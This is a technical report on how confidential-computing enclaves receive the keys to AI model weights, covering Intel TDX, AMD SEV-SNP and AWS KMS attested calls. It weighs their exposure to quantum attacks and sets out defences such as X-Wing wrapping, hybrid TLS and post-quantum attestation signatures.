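### How the key service releases the data key

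Intel (2024) published a working example of key release for a machine-learning model in a TDX virtual machine. It uses Intel Trust Authority, a service that checks attestations, and a separate program called the Key Broker Service. The process runs as follows:

1. The program in the enclave creates an RSA key pair and obtains a quote tied to the public key.
2. It sends the quote and the public key to Intel Trust Authority, which checks the quote and returns a signed attestation token containing the public key.
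3. The enclave sends the token to the Key Broker Service and asks for the key to the model.
4. The Key Broker Service compares the token with the release policy for that key. If every value matches, it fetches the key from a key management system, which applies a policy of its own.
5. The Key Broker Service encrypts the model's key with a new AES key, and encrypts the AES key with the enclave's RSA public key.
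6. The enclave uses its RSA private key to recover the AES key, then the model's key, and then the model.

The RSA step uses RSA-OAEP. The model's key is encrypted with AES, but its secrecy depends on RSA because the same reply contains the AES key, encrypted with RSA.

Intel calls this arrangement passport mode because the enclave obtains its token in advance and then presents it. The Key Broker Service also supports a background-check mode, described in Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024), in which the enclave asks for the key without a token. The Key Broker Service gets a nonce from Intel Trust Authority and passes it to the enclave, which returns a quote, the nonce and its public key. The Key Broker Service then submits the quote for checking.

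In background-check mode, the nonce that the key service just supplied shows that the quote is fresh. In passport mode, the key service relies on the token being recent. A thief who replays a stolen token still can't read the reply, because it is encrypted to the original enclave's public key.

The Key Broker Service doesn't store keys, but it handles the model's key unencrypted in step 5. An owner therefore has to protect the service's machine and its connection to the key management system, neither of which the enclave's attestation covers. If that connection uses a classical key exchange, an eavesdropper could record the traffic and later recover the model's key with a quantum computer, however well the owner protects the link to the enclave.

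### Who runs the verifier and the key service

An owner can check attestations itself, since the chip makers publish the certificates it needs. Many will instead use a service that checks the hardware's evidence and issues a token, as in Intel's example. Google Cloud Attestation and Microsoft's Azure Attestation work similarly. Intel can also send evidence from NVIDIA GPUs to NVIDIA's verification service and then include that evidence in the same token.

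Google's Confidential Space runs one approved program on data that others supply, using attestation and a hardened operating system. In *Innovate with Confidential Computing* (Kolga and Lo, 2025), Google presents its attestation tokens as proof for services that release secrets, including services outside Google. For example, a program can present its token to AWS, so a model owner can keep the data key with one cloud provider and run the model at another. The provider that operates the machine then doesn't hold the key.

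The same company may still run the machine and check its attestation. In July 2025, Kolga and Lo announced Intel Trust Authority as an independent verifier for TDX machines at Google. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* date the system image that introduced this option to May 2026.

An owner should also check which hardware a token's evidence comes from. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the `attester_tcb` field has the value `INTEL` for Confidential Space on TDX, which means the evidence comes from Intel's hardware. For machines with AMD SEV, Kolga and Lo describe attestation through a virtual TPM. Google's infrastructure provides the virtual TPM, so the evidence depends more on Google.

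Confidential Space became generally available on machines with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in April 2026. The supported machine type has one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the 400 gigabytes of weights in NVIDIA's test model.

Using a separate verifier adds another signature that an attacker could forge. Intel signs its tokens with RSA, using PS384 by default and RS256 on request. Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token* also shows RS256. A key service that accepts tokens usually doesn't see the chip's signature, so an attacker who could forge the verifier's signature would not need to break any hardware key. The forged token could contain the approved measurements and the attacker's own public key. However, a verifier can change its signing algorithm in software once the key services that rely on its tokens support the new one.

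### The public-key operations and their algorithms

Nearly all the public-key cryptography in this process uses RSA or elliptic curves. If Valsorda is right about a classical attack on 256-bit curves, TDX quotes would be vulnerable before any large quantum computer exists, because they rely on P-256. AMD's reports use the larger curve P-384.

| Operation | Purpose | Present algorithm |
|---|---|---|
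| Quoting Enclave signs the TDX quote | Authenticity | ECDSA P-256 |
| Provisioning Certification Enclave certifies the attestation key | Authenticity | ECDSA P-256 |
| Intel signs PCK certificates and revocation lists | Authenticity | ECDSA P-256 |
| Intel machine encrypts its shared platform keys for registration | Secrecy | Classical public-key encryption |
| AMD Secure Processor signs the attestation report with the VCEK or VLEK | Authenticity | ECDSA P-384 |
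| AMD signs the VCEK and intermediate certificates | Authenticity | RSA-4096 |
| Model owner signs AMD's optional identity block | Authenticity | ECDSA P-384 |
| Verifier signs the attestation token | Authenticity | RSA (PS384 or RS256 at Intel; RS256 in Microsoft's examples) |
| Key service encrypts the reply to the enclave's public key | Secrecy | RSA-OAEP in Intel's Key Broker Service |
| TLS key exchange between the enclave, verifier, key service and key management system | Secrecy | X25519MLKEM768 if both ends support it; otherwise usually X25519 or P-256 |
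| TLS servers sign their handshakes | Authenticity | Usually RSA or ECDSA |

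## What could a quantum attacker record now or forge later, and can software fix it?

An attacker with a quantum computer could get a data key out of the key-release process by decrypting an old recording of the key on its way to an enclave, or by forging an attestation so that the key service sends the key again. An attacker can start recording today but can't forge an attestation this way until the computer exists, and the forgery works only while the key service still releases the key.

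### What each attack takes

To use a recording, the attacker needs the enclave's public key, the key service's reply and a copy of the encrypted weights. If the service wrapped the data key with RSA, the attacker can use Shor's algorithm to compute the enclave's private key from the public one and then unwrap the data key.

An attacker could store a million recorded key releases in roughly half a gigabyte, because with RSA-2048 the public key and the wrapped key are about 256 bytes each. The owner sends the same data key to every enclave that runs the model, encrypted under a different temporary key each time, so the attacker has to break only one temporary key to recover the data key.

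A forger who has computed an attestation key from its public certificate can copy the approved measurements from any genuine attestation. The forger also has to include the key service's current nonce in the forged attestation and get past any other access controls. AWS KMS, for example, requires account credentials as well as an attestation, according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026).

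A successful forger gets every data key the policy allows the imitated enclave, including keys to weights that the owner encrypted years earlier. The owner can stop this by making the key service refuse the old signature algorithms or by deleting the data key, but neither step protects traffic that an attacker has already recorded.

### A model released in 2027

Suppose a company starts running a model in January 2027 and expects the weights to be worth stealing until January 2032. The company wraps the data key with RSA and accepts attestations with elliptic-curve signatures. In 2027, an attacker records one key release and copies the encrypted weights.

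Forecasts of when a capable quantum computer will exist differ by several years. ITPro's *The time to act is now* (2026) reports that earlier projections pointed to the mid-2030s, and that Google said in March one could exist by 2029. FedTech's *Why Federal Agencies Can’t Wait on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes Eric Kessler, a senior manager at AWS, who expects devices that might come close to breaking current cryptography before the end of the decade. AWS plans to offer customers a machine from its partner QuEra by 2028 that can run up to a million operations on hundreds of error-corrected qubits. That machine would be far too small to break RSA-2048, which takes billions of operations.

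The table shows how many years the attacker would have to exploit the weights while they still have value.

| Quantum computer exists from January | Years of exposure from the recording | Years of exposure to forgery if the key service always accepts classical attestations | Years of exposure to forgery if it refuses them from January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2030 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
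| 2031 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2035 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company can still reduce its exposure to forgery in 2029, but after 2027 it can't reduce its exposure from the recording. If it switches to post-quantum wrapping in January 2028, the attacker's recording still contains the data key, which still decrypts the attacker's copy of the weights. Rotating the wrapping key inside the key service doesn't help either. Trail of Bits notes that after an AWS customer rotates a compromised KMS key, the data keys it protected can still be decrypted.

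The recording can also remain a threat after the model is retired. If the company shuts the model down and deletes the data key in 2032, but the weights have dangerous capabilities that will still matter in 2040, an attacker could use a quantum computer built in 2035 to decrypt the recording. The weights would then be exposed for the five years to 2040. A forger in 2035 would get nothing, because the key service would have no key to release.

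The US government's deadlines follow the same order. According to FedTech, an executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. If the company waited until the end of 2030 to adopt post-quantum key establishment, attackers could record four years of key releases for its model.

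This example assumes that elliptic curves stay secure until a quantum computer exists. If Valsorda is right about a classical attack on 256-bit curves, anyone who has that attack could already decrypt data keys wrapped with X25519 or P-256, though RSA wrapping would probably stay secure for longer.

### How AWS sends a key to an enclave

In AWS Nitro Enclaves, the hypervisor isolates a virtual machine from the customer's rented machine, called the parent instance. The parent carries all of the enclave's network traffic. AWS signs the attestation, so the customer relies on AWS rather than on a chip maker. A related feature, NitroTPM, attests an entire rented machine, which is often more useful for AI models because Nitro enclaves have traditionally had no access to GPUs.

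An enclave can include its attestation in a request to KMS, which AWS calls an attested call. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation support in Amazon KMS* lists five operations that accept an attestation. The two that matter most for weights are GenerateDataKey, which creates a data key, and Decrypt, which unwraps an existing one. In an attested call, KMS encrypts the data key to the public key in the attestation, so the data key isn't protected by TLS alone.

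GenerateDataKey also returns the wrapped copy that the customer stores beside the weights, and that copy normally relies only on AES-256. The enclave's copy is weaker because it relies on RSA. In December 2025, AWS's *RecipientInfo* (2025) allowed only `RSAES_OAEP_SHA_256` for it, and AWS's *Decrypt* still listed no other algorithm in late August 2026. That algorithm is RSA encryption with a padding method that uses the hash function SHA-256. The hash gives no protection against Shor's algorithm, which attacks the RSA key itself.

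By early November 2026, AWS had added ML-KEM keys to KMS. *Post-quantum keys in Amazon KMS* says AWS is following an IETF draft for post-quantum public-key encryption as a replacement for RSA, but it doesn't mention attested calls. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that attested calls still used RSA then. An owner can find out by checking which values KMS accepts in the `KeyEncryptionAlgorithm` field of a request.

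The new ML-KEM keys do not fill this gap, because KMS holds the private key and key release needs it to be in the enclave. If an enclave called Decapsulate (KMS's name for Decaps), KMS would have to send back the shared secret, and TLS or RSA would have to protect that reply. The new keys suit a sender outside AWS who wants to deliver a secret to someone with a KMS account.

### Who can record the RSA ciphertext

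The answer depends on where the TLS connection ends. Trail of Bits recommends ending it inside the enclave, with Amazon's certificate authority built into the enclave's program so that the parent can't pose as KMS. The parent then forwards only encrypted TLS traffic. An attacker who recorded that traffic would have to break the TLS key exchange before reaching the RSA ciphertext, so using X25519MLKEM768 for that exchange is enough to protect the data key.

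AWS also lets customers make attested calls with its ordinary programming libraries. The enclave can pass its attestation to a program on the parent, which calls KMS and returns the reply. The RSA ciphertext passes through the parent, which can't decrypt it today, but whoever controls the parent can save it, and the parent often handles the encrypted weights too. Hybrid TLS between the parent and KMS protects the ciphertext from network eavesdroppers but not from the parent.

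| Where TLS ends | TLS key exchange | Who, outside AWS, could record a data key that a quantum computer could open |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Classical | Whoever controls the parent; anyone on the network path |
| Enclave | X25519MLKEM768 | Nobody |
| Parent | Classical | Whoever controls the parent; anyone on the network path |
| Parent | X25519MLKEM768 | Whoever controls the parent |

The second and fourth rows look the same in the customer's log. CloudTrail records the key exchange of whichever machine connected to KMS, which is `X25519MLKEM768` in both cases. The owner has to check the enclave's code to confirm that the enclave opens the connection itself.

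A malicious parent that makes the calls can also collect keys that the enclave never requested. Trail of Bits found that KMS accepts an attestation for up to five minutes and doesn't tie it to the rest of the request. A parent with the right account credentials could therefore submit the same attestation with every wrapped data key that the policy lets the enclave open. KMS would encrypt all of them to the same RSA key, and one future run of Shor's algorithm would open them all. Giving each model its own KMS key, and each enclave access to only one of those keys, limits the damage to a single model. If TLS ends inside the enclave, the parent never sees a valid attestation to reuse.

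Trail of Bits thinks AWS KMS probably ends the TLS connection and encrypts the reply outside its hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that hold the wrapping keys. If so, an insider with access to the systems that do this might be able to see the RSA ciphertext or even the data key, and hybrid TLS wouldn't prevent that.

With NitroTPM, the attested environment is the whole rented machine, so there is no parent instance. When a program on that machine calls KMS directly, its TLS connection ends inside the attested environment, so hybrid TLS protects the reply all the way from KMS to the program.

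### Wrapping the data key with ML-KEM

An owner who runs the key service can remove RSA without any change to the hardware. The enclave generates a post-quantum key pair and uses the report data field to bind it to the attestation. One suitable algorithm is X-Wing, a hybrid KEM that combines ML-KEM-768 and X25519. With X-Wing, the process is:

1. The enclave receives a nonce and generates an X-Wing key pair. The public key is 1,216 bytes long.
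2. It puts SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key) in the report data and requests an attestation, which the key service checks in the usual way.
3. The key service runs Encaps on the public key, which produces a 32-byte secret and a 1,120-byte ciphertext.
4. It derives an AES-256 key from the secret, encrypts the data key with it and sends both ciphertexts.
5. The enclave runs Decaps, derives the same AES key, decrypts the data key and erases its private key.

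The processor signs the report data without interpreting it, so the public key can belong to any algorithm. If a separate verifier checks the attestation, its token has to carry the new public key or a hash of that key to the key service.

X-Wing calculates its secret as follows:

secret = SHA3-256(ML-KEM secret ‖ X25519 secret ‖ sender's X25519 public key ‖ receiver's X25519 public key ‖ fixed label)

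X-Wing includes both X25519 public keys in its hash, which prevents the flipped-bit attack that Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn about outside TLS. If an attacker flips the bit that X25519 ignores, the hash input changes and so does the secret. X-Wing can leave the ML-KEM ciphertext out of the hash because ML-KEM's re-encryption check already ties its secret to that ciphertext.

Post-quantum wrapping protects recorded traffic even if the attestation has a classical signature. An attacker who records the whole exchange in 2027 and computes the processor's signing key in 2035 can sign any attestation, but the key service encrypted its 2027 reply to the enclave's X-Wing key. To decrypt the reply, the attacker must still break both ML-KEM-768 and X25519, and the signing key helps with neither.

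The owner also has to withdraw approval from the old software. The host chooses which program to start, so a malicious host can start an earlier version that uses RSA and record an RSA-wrapped key if the key service still accepts that version's measurements. Besides adding the new version's measurements to its policy, the service should delete the old ones and refuse RSA keys.

AWS KMS customers can't use this method in attested calls while RSA is the only permitted algorithm. An enclave could put the hash of an X-Wing key in the attestation's `user_data` field, but Trail of Bits notes that KMS ignores that field. The owner would have to run a separate key service to check the attestation and wrap the data key. That service could keep its own keys in KMS, but the KMS policy would have to trust the service instead of the enclave, and the owner would have to secure the machine it runs on.

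### Using hybrid TLS instead

The enclave and the key service can also rely on X25519MLKEM768 to protect the data key. If the enclave connects as the client, the key service needs evidence that the client end of the TLS connection is in the attested enclave and not in a program on the host. Otherwise, the host could open the TLS connection itself, pass on the enclave's genuine attestation and receive the data key.

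TLS 1.3 lets both ends derive a value, called an exporter, from the session's secrets and the handshake transcript. The enclave can put a hash of the nonce and this value in the report data, and the key service can compare it with a hash it computes itself. If the host intercepts the enclave's connection and opens another to the key service, the two sessions have different exporter values, so the check fails.

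This approach doesn't need new wrapping code, but it protects the data key only inside the TLS connection. If a load balancer in front of the key service ends TLS, the data key travels the rest of the path outside that connection. X-Wing wrapping protects the key everywhere between the program that wraps it and the enclave, whatever happens to TLS. Using both adds only a few kilobytes per release and protects the owner if there is a mistake in either one.

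For attested calls to AWS KMS, the simplest remedy is hybrid TLS that starts inside the enclave. AWS supports hybrid TLS on every KMS endpoint, including FIPS endpoints. The enclave should offer only hybrid groups, because the parent instance controls the network and can block any handshake that contains an ML-KEM share. If the enclave retried with a classical key exchange after a failure, the parent could force a weaker connection.

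### What the software fix leaves open

Post-quantum wrapping does not protect against forged attestations. Once an attacker can forge them, the key service will encrypt the data key to the attacker's own public key, even if it uses X-Wing correctly. The service has to stop accepting classical signatures before attackers can forge them, which requires processors, or signing software on the host, that can produce post-quantum signatures.

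A quantum attacker may be able to get the data key without forging an attestation. Trail of Bits explains that a developer can sign a Nitro enclave's program and write a KMS policy that admits any program with the developer's certificate, so the policy doesn't have to change with each version. But a quantum attacker could compute the developer's signing key, sign a program that leaks the data key and get a genuine attestation for it. The attacker would still need the right credentials to use the attestation. A policy that lists the exact measurement of each approved program doesn't have this weakness.

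The enclave also has to know who sent the data key, because anyone can run Encaps on a public key, just as anyone can encrypt with an RSA public key. Trail of Bits describes how an attacker who controls the traffic could send an AWS enclave a data key of their choice. The enclave might then load the attacker's weights. TLS prevents this if the enclave checks the server's certificate, though a quantum attacker could eventually forge the certificate. An owner can avoid the problem by putting a hash of the correct weights in the enclave's program, where the attestation covers it.

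The remaining uncertainty is the security of ML-KEM itself. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic's November 2026 papers led the company to lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-KEM uses, and raise its confidence in unstructured ones. The independent panel that reviewed the papers expects others to improve the attack soon. It recommends hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, which favours X-Wing over ML-KEM alone for wrapping.

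MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the same panel advised organisations to design systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly. That works well for signatures, because a key service can stop accepting a broken signature algorithm before it releases another key. It helps less with key wrapping. If someone broke ML-KEM in 2031, an owner could replace it the same day, but only X25519 would protect the key releases an attacker had recorded since 2027, and a quantum computer could break that too. For key wrapping, choosing a strong algorithm at the start therefore matters more than being able to change it later.

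### What the cloud providers' products cover

Google Cloud's key service, Cloud KMS, offers several of the parts an owner would need. According to the *Cloud KMS release notes*, Google added ML-KEM-768, ML-KEM-1024 and X-Wing in preview in September 2025 and made post-quantum signatures generally available in July 2026. In August 2026, it added quantum-safe key import in preview, which lets customers bring their own keys.

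Like AWS, Cloud KMS holds the private halves of its KEM keys, so a program in an enclave would still need to receive the resulting secret safely. Key import protects a different secret, which may be the key that wraps all of a company's data keys. An attacker who decrypted a recording of the import could unwrap every data key stored under that key without attacking any enclave. Google's older import methods use RSA, so an owner who relied on one should consider creating a new wrapping key and re-encrypting any valuable weights under new data keys.

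One of the new import methods is named `HPKE_KEM_XWING_HKDF_SHA256_AES_256_GCM`. The "hybrid" in HPKE (Hybrid Public Key Encryption) refers to combining public-key and symmetric cryptography. X-Wing produces the secret, HKDF derives an AES key from it, and AES-256 encrypts the customer's key. The other two methods replace X-Wing with ML-KEM-768 or ML-KEM-1024, so they have no elliptic-curve protection even though they are also called hybrid.

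None of the three methods combines ML-KEM-1024, the largest size, with a classical algorithm, although the panel recommended both high security levels and hybrids. An owner can get both by choosing the ML-KEM-1024 method and sending the import request over a connection that uses X25519MLKEM768. An eavesdropper would then have to break the TLS key exchange as well as ML-KEM-1024.

The post-quantum features that providers have announced protect only part of the key-release process, although the announcements are easy to read as covering all of it. FedTech describes AWS's migration path as already in production, and points to hybrid key exchange in KMS, S3 and CloudFront and to ML-DSA signatures in KMS. The hybrid key exchange protects a recorded key release from later decryption if TLS ends inside the attested environment. The ML-DSA keys don't prevent forged attestations, because customers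 use them to sign their own messages and AWS signs Nitro attestations separately. Google's post-quantum signing keys have the same limit. According to AWS's documentation, post-quantum keys protect only the data and signatures that customers use them for.

AWS correctly says that its symmetric encryption is already quantum-resistant. That encryption protects the wrapped data key that a customer stores beside the weights, but not the RSA-wrapped copy that KMS sends to an enclave.

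Google Cloud KMS has a similar gap. Its chart shows customers which of their asymmetric keys a quantum computer could break, but it can't include a temporary RSA key that an enclave generates for a single key release, because that key is never stored in Cloud KMS. A company could replace every key on the chart and still use RSA to encrypt the data keys it sends to enclaves.

An owner assessing a "post-quantum" enclave product should therefore ask the vendor which algorithm encrypts the data key to the enclave, where the TLS connection ends and which algorithm signs the attestation. If post-quantum methods protect the data key and the TLS connection but not the attestation signature, the vendor can protect a model released in 2027 against attackers who record traffic to decrypt later, but will still need a date for replacing the signature algorithm.

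## How far have Intel and AMD moved attestation to post-quantum signatures?

Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced a date for post-quantum signatures on attestations. Intel still signs TDX quotes with P-256, and AMD still signs SEV-SNP reports with P-384. Both companies have started the post-quantum transition with the signatures that a processor checks on its own firmware.

### What Intel has shipped and promised

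In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) lists its move to larger symmetric keys as complete and the signing of processor firmware with algorithms from the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules as nearing completion. Its work on the new NIST standards for signatures and key establishment is still in progress, and attestation quotes with post-quantum signatures would belong in this last group. Intel says all its new platforms will use post-quantum algorithms "across the full stack by 2030".

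Two of these features reached servers in 2024 with Xeon 6. One is stronger memory encryption. According to an Intel support page, TDX uses a 128-bit AES key on Xeon processors up to the fifth generation and a 256-bit key on Xeon 6. The longer key makes little practical difference, because by Valsorda's estimate AES-128 was already far out of a quantum computer's reach. AMD lists 256-bit memory encryption for its EPYC 9004 processors, released in 2022, although Intel says it was first to bring quantum-resistant memory encryption to servers.

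The other feature is microcode authentication. Microcode is the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, and Intel can update it after a machine is sold. The processor loads an update only if Intel's signature on it is valid. An attacker who could forge that signature with a quantum computer could load their own microcode on a machine they control and make it attest to software it isn't running. Xeon 6 guards against this but does not protect the signature on the quote itself.

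Intel's report doesn't say whether the new firmware signatures cover the TDX module, which measures each enclave. Neither its post-quantum pages nor Intel's *Securing the Future* mentions TDX quotes, though *Securing the Future* does mention work on TLS and SPDM. Taken literally, "the full stack" includes attestation, but the promise covers only new platforms, so it gives no date for the machines that data centres already own.

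### What AMD has shipped

AMD's SEV page lists an improved root of trust in the AMD Secure Processor, an integrated Caliptra, and post-quantum support marked "LMS only" as new features of the EPYC 9006. It gives no further detail. A root of trust is the component that starts first and checks the firmware that loads after it. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* also places the processor's post-quantum cryptography in the root of trust.

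AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. Its first generation can check LMS signatures on firmware but signs its own statements with P-384. The second generation added ML-DSA. AMD's "LMS only" therefore suggests that it uses the first generation, though AMD has not said so. A Caliptra block that signed with ML-DSA would not by itself make SEV-SNP reports post-quantum, because the Secure Processor's firmware signs those with a different key.

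Few owners can use an EPYC 9006 yet. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores* says the first models were due to ship in the last quarter of 2026, and TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* says the full range won't ship until 2027.

| | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit memory encryption for enclaves | Xeon 6 | EPYC 9004 and later |
| Post-quantum check on the processor's own code | Microcode on Xeon 6; other firmware "nearing completion" | LMS on EPYC 9006 |
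| Signature on the attestation | P-256 | P-384 |
| Maker's certificates | P-256 | RSA-4096 |
| Public target for post-quantum algorithms | All new platforms by 2030 | None found |

### How an LMS signature works

LMS stands for Leighton–Micali signatures. Its security depends only on a hash function, which anyone can compute forwards but nobody can feasibly reverse.

Suppose a signer wants to sign a number between 0 and 255. The signer picks a random secret x, hashes it 255 times and publishes the result. To sign the number 100, the signer hashes x 100 times and reveals that value. The verifier hashes it another 155 times and checks that the result matches the published value.

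This isn't yet secure, because anyone who sees the signature on 100 can hash it once more and get a valid signature on 101. The signer therefore uses a second secret, y, to sign a checksum, 255 − 100 = 155. To change the message to 101, a forger would also need to sign the checksum 154, which requires reversing a hash.

A key like this is safe for only one message. If the signer also signed 200 with the same key, the checksum would be 55. The forger would then have the message chain from step 100 and the checksum chain from step 55. To sign 150, the forger would hash each value 50 times, reaching step 150 on the message chain and step 105, the correct checksum, on the other.

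A real LMS signature covers a 32-byte hash of the firmware, one byte per chain, with two more chains for the checksum. To sign more than once, the signer prepares many one-time keys and hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value is left, which goes into the public key. With 1,024 one-time keys, each signature contains 34 chain values, a random value and the ten hashes that connect its one-time key to the public key. Including a few labels, the signature is 1,452 bytes and the public key is 56 bytes.

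### Why LMS suits firmware but not attestation

A chip maker signs perhaps a few dozen firmware releases in a processor's lifetime, so it can sign them all on one well-guarded machine that keeps track of the keys it has used. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, explain that the device itself only checks signatures, so it doesn't need to track used keys. They prefer hash-based signatures for firmware partly because cryptographers have studied hash functions longer than lattice problems. HAWK's collapse supports that choice, since a check built into a chip may have to last as long as the chip.

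In attestation, the processor signs the reports. Any enclave can request one at any time, so a busy machine could need a great many signatures. At ten reports a second, an LMS key with 2²⁰ (about a million) one-time keys would run out in 29 hours. A malicious customer could deliberately use it up.

The processor would also have to remember which one-time keys it had used, even after losing power. If it kept that record on a disk the host controls, the host could restore an older copy, get two signatures from the same one-time key, and use them to forge a third. The processor would need its own memory that it can write to often and that nobody outside can reset.

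AMD's signing keys also change with every firmware update. Generating an LMS key with a million one-time keys takes about nine billion hash computations, and AMD would have to do this for every chip and firmware version to issue the certificates.

SLH-DSA, the hash-based signature that NIST standardised as FIPS 205 and Intel helped write, does not require the signer to keep a record of used keys. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, and signing is slow. D'Onghia and Lioy argue that attestation needs fast signing because attesting more often detects a compromise sooner. That argument applies to continuous monitoring, but key release needs only one attestation each time an enclave starts, so a model owner could accept slow signing.

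### Post-quantum signatures don't fit AMD's report

ML-DSA is the more likely replacement because it needs no record of used keys and signs much faster than SLH-DSA. CNSA 2.0 specifies the largest size, ML-DSA-87. AMD would have to change the report format whichever size it chose.

An SEV-SNP report reserves 512 bytes for the signature, and a P-384 signature is 96 bytes long. The table compares that field with the signature sizes of other algorithms. The figures for FN-DSA, a lattice signature that NIST has chosen but not yet published as a standard, come from D'Onghia and Lioy. Those for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA come from *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation* by Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy.

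| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signature compared with AMD's 512-byte field |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | Fits |
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | Fits |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | 1.3 times the size |
| LMS with 1,024 one-time keys | 56 | 1,452 | 2.8 times |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 4.7 times |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 6.5 times |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 9 times |
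| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 15 times |

Even the smallest ML-DSA signature is larger than the whole 1,184-byte SEV-SNP report. Programs that read the report rely on that size. For example, Google's *abi.go*, part of an open-source SEV-SNP library, sets the size as a constant and defines a code for ECDSA P-384 signatures. AMD could assign a new code to ML-DSA, but the library would also need a new report layout.

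The certificates grow as well. To check a report today, a verifier needs the report's signature, the chip's certificate and the intermediate certificate. Counting only public keys and signatures, that is

96 + (96 + 512) + (512 + 512) = 1,728 bytes

With ML-DSA-87 throughout, it would be

4,627 + 2 × (2,592 + 4,627) = 19,065 bytes

That is 11 times as much, but the larger cost is changing every program that expects the old format.

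### Intel's new quote format

Intel is already changing its quote format. The Linux patches that would let the TDX module sign its own quotes use a framework called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Each boot stage measures the next and adds a certificate, so the quote carries a certificate chain from the hardware to the enclave.

Intel engineer Sathyanarayanan (2026), in *[PATCH v1 0/3] Increase CoCo attestation report buffer size* wrote that current quotes are usually under 8 kilobytes, that DICE quotes can exceed 100 kilobytes, and that post-quantum signatures and certificates could take them to several megabytes. An enclave receives its quote in a memory buffer it shares with the host, so the quote can't be larger than the buffer. Linux has since enlarged the TDX buffer from 8 to 128 kilobytes.

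In July 2026, Fang (2026), in *[PATCH v3 0/4] tdx-guest*, wrote that 128 kilobytes might not be enough either, because post-quantum certificate chains are 10 to 15 times larger than current ones. Fang proposed that Linux read the maximum quote size from the TDX module instead of using a fixed number. The kernel developer Rick Edgecombe replied the same day that the work should pause. Developers had justified part of the DICE design as a way to avoid changing the buffer inside enclaves, but Fang's patches changed that buffer.

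The exchange is good evidence that Intel's engineers expect post-quantum quotes, but it doesn't show when they will be available. The cover letter of *[PATCH v2 00/17] Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* doesn't name a signature algorithm. Intel lists its specification for the feature, dated February 2026, as not final.

According to the cover letter, Linux sets aside memory for quotes when it starts TDX, and updating the TDX module on a running machine can't raise the maximum quote size. A cloud provider switching from classical to post-quantum quotes would therefore probably have to restart the host and stop or move every enclave on it.

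DICE could also end the need for operators to register machines with Intel, which would leave attackers one less long-lived secret to record. DICE quotes contain all their own evidence, so a machine no longer has to get a certificate from Intel first. However, the cover letter doesn't mention registration.

Intel will keep the old signing method for some time. In a June message, *[PATCH 04/15] x86/virt/tdx* (2026), Fang explained that TDX can fall back to the existing signing software where DICE is unavailable. That helps operators with mixed machines, but if a key service accepts both kinds of quote, an attacker who can break P-256 could get past it by forging the old kind.

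### Verifiers and older machines

Every key service and attestation service has to support the new signatures before owners can rely on them. The release notes for version 1.24 of Intel's attestation software, released in December 2025, list no post-quantum support (Intel, 2025). Intel's public root key is written into the verification library, so replacing the root means that everyone who uses the library has to install a new version. Even small changes in size take work. In the same release, Intel had to enlarge the enclave that checks quotes to hold a long certificate revocation list.

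ML-DSA generates a key pair from a 32-byte seed, so a chip could derive its signing key from the secret it already holds, much as AMD's chips derive a P-384 key. AMD could in principle add ML-DSA to existing processors with a firmware update, though it has not said that it will.

Such an update would leave a gap on older processors, because the code that checks the firmware's signature is fixed when the chip is made and, on those chips, checks a classical signature. A quantum attacker who controlled the machine could forge AMD's signature, load altered firmware and have the chip sign false reports with its new ML-DSA key. This is harder than computing a key from a public certificate because it requires a real machine, but cloud operators have plenty of those. Xeon 6 and EPYC 9006 are better candidates for such an update than earlier generations because they already have a post-quantum check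 on at least some of the code that post-quantum attestation would depend on.

Intel's and AMD's measurements don't need to change, because both companies use SHA-384, one of the hash functions that D'Onghia and Lioy recommend for post-quantum measurement.

If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, P-384 would be a quick stopgap for Intel's quotes, since P-384 signatures are only 32 bytes longer than P-256 ones. But Intel's quote format has a dedicated structure for P-256 signatures, so the switch would still require changes to both the signing software and the verifiers.

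### Testing ML-DSA in an attestation system

Vaccaro and colleagues have already built post-quantum attestation for a different kind of hardware, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which signs measurements of a machine with an attestation key. They added ML-DSA-87 to Keylime, an open-source framework that uses TPMs to check the state of remote machines. No TPM chip with post-quantum signatures was on sale, so they used a software TPM running in the protected area of an Arm processor. They also had to modify the software between Keylime and the TPM.

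They tested the system on an emulated Arm board running on a laptop.

| Algorithm | Time to create an attestation key | Time to produce a quote | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 15.97 s | 0.72 s | 256 bytes |
| ECDSA P-256 | 12.72 s | 0.28 s | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 11.86 s | 0.72 s | 4,627 bytes |

Vaccaro and colleagues' conclusion that ML-DSA adds no time overhead holds against RSA but not against ECDSA, which Intel and AMD use. ML-DSA quotes took more than two and a half times as long as ECDSA quotes. The absolute times are a poor guide to performance on server processors because emulation slows everything down, but the extra 0.44 seconds would hardly matter for key release anyway.

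The test shows that ordinary attestation software can handle a 4,627-byte signature, but it doesn't cover the hardest parts of Intel's and AMD's problem, which are certifying millions of chips with new keys and changing a fixed report format.

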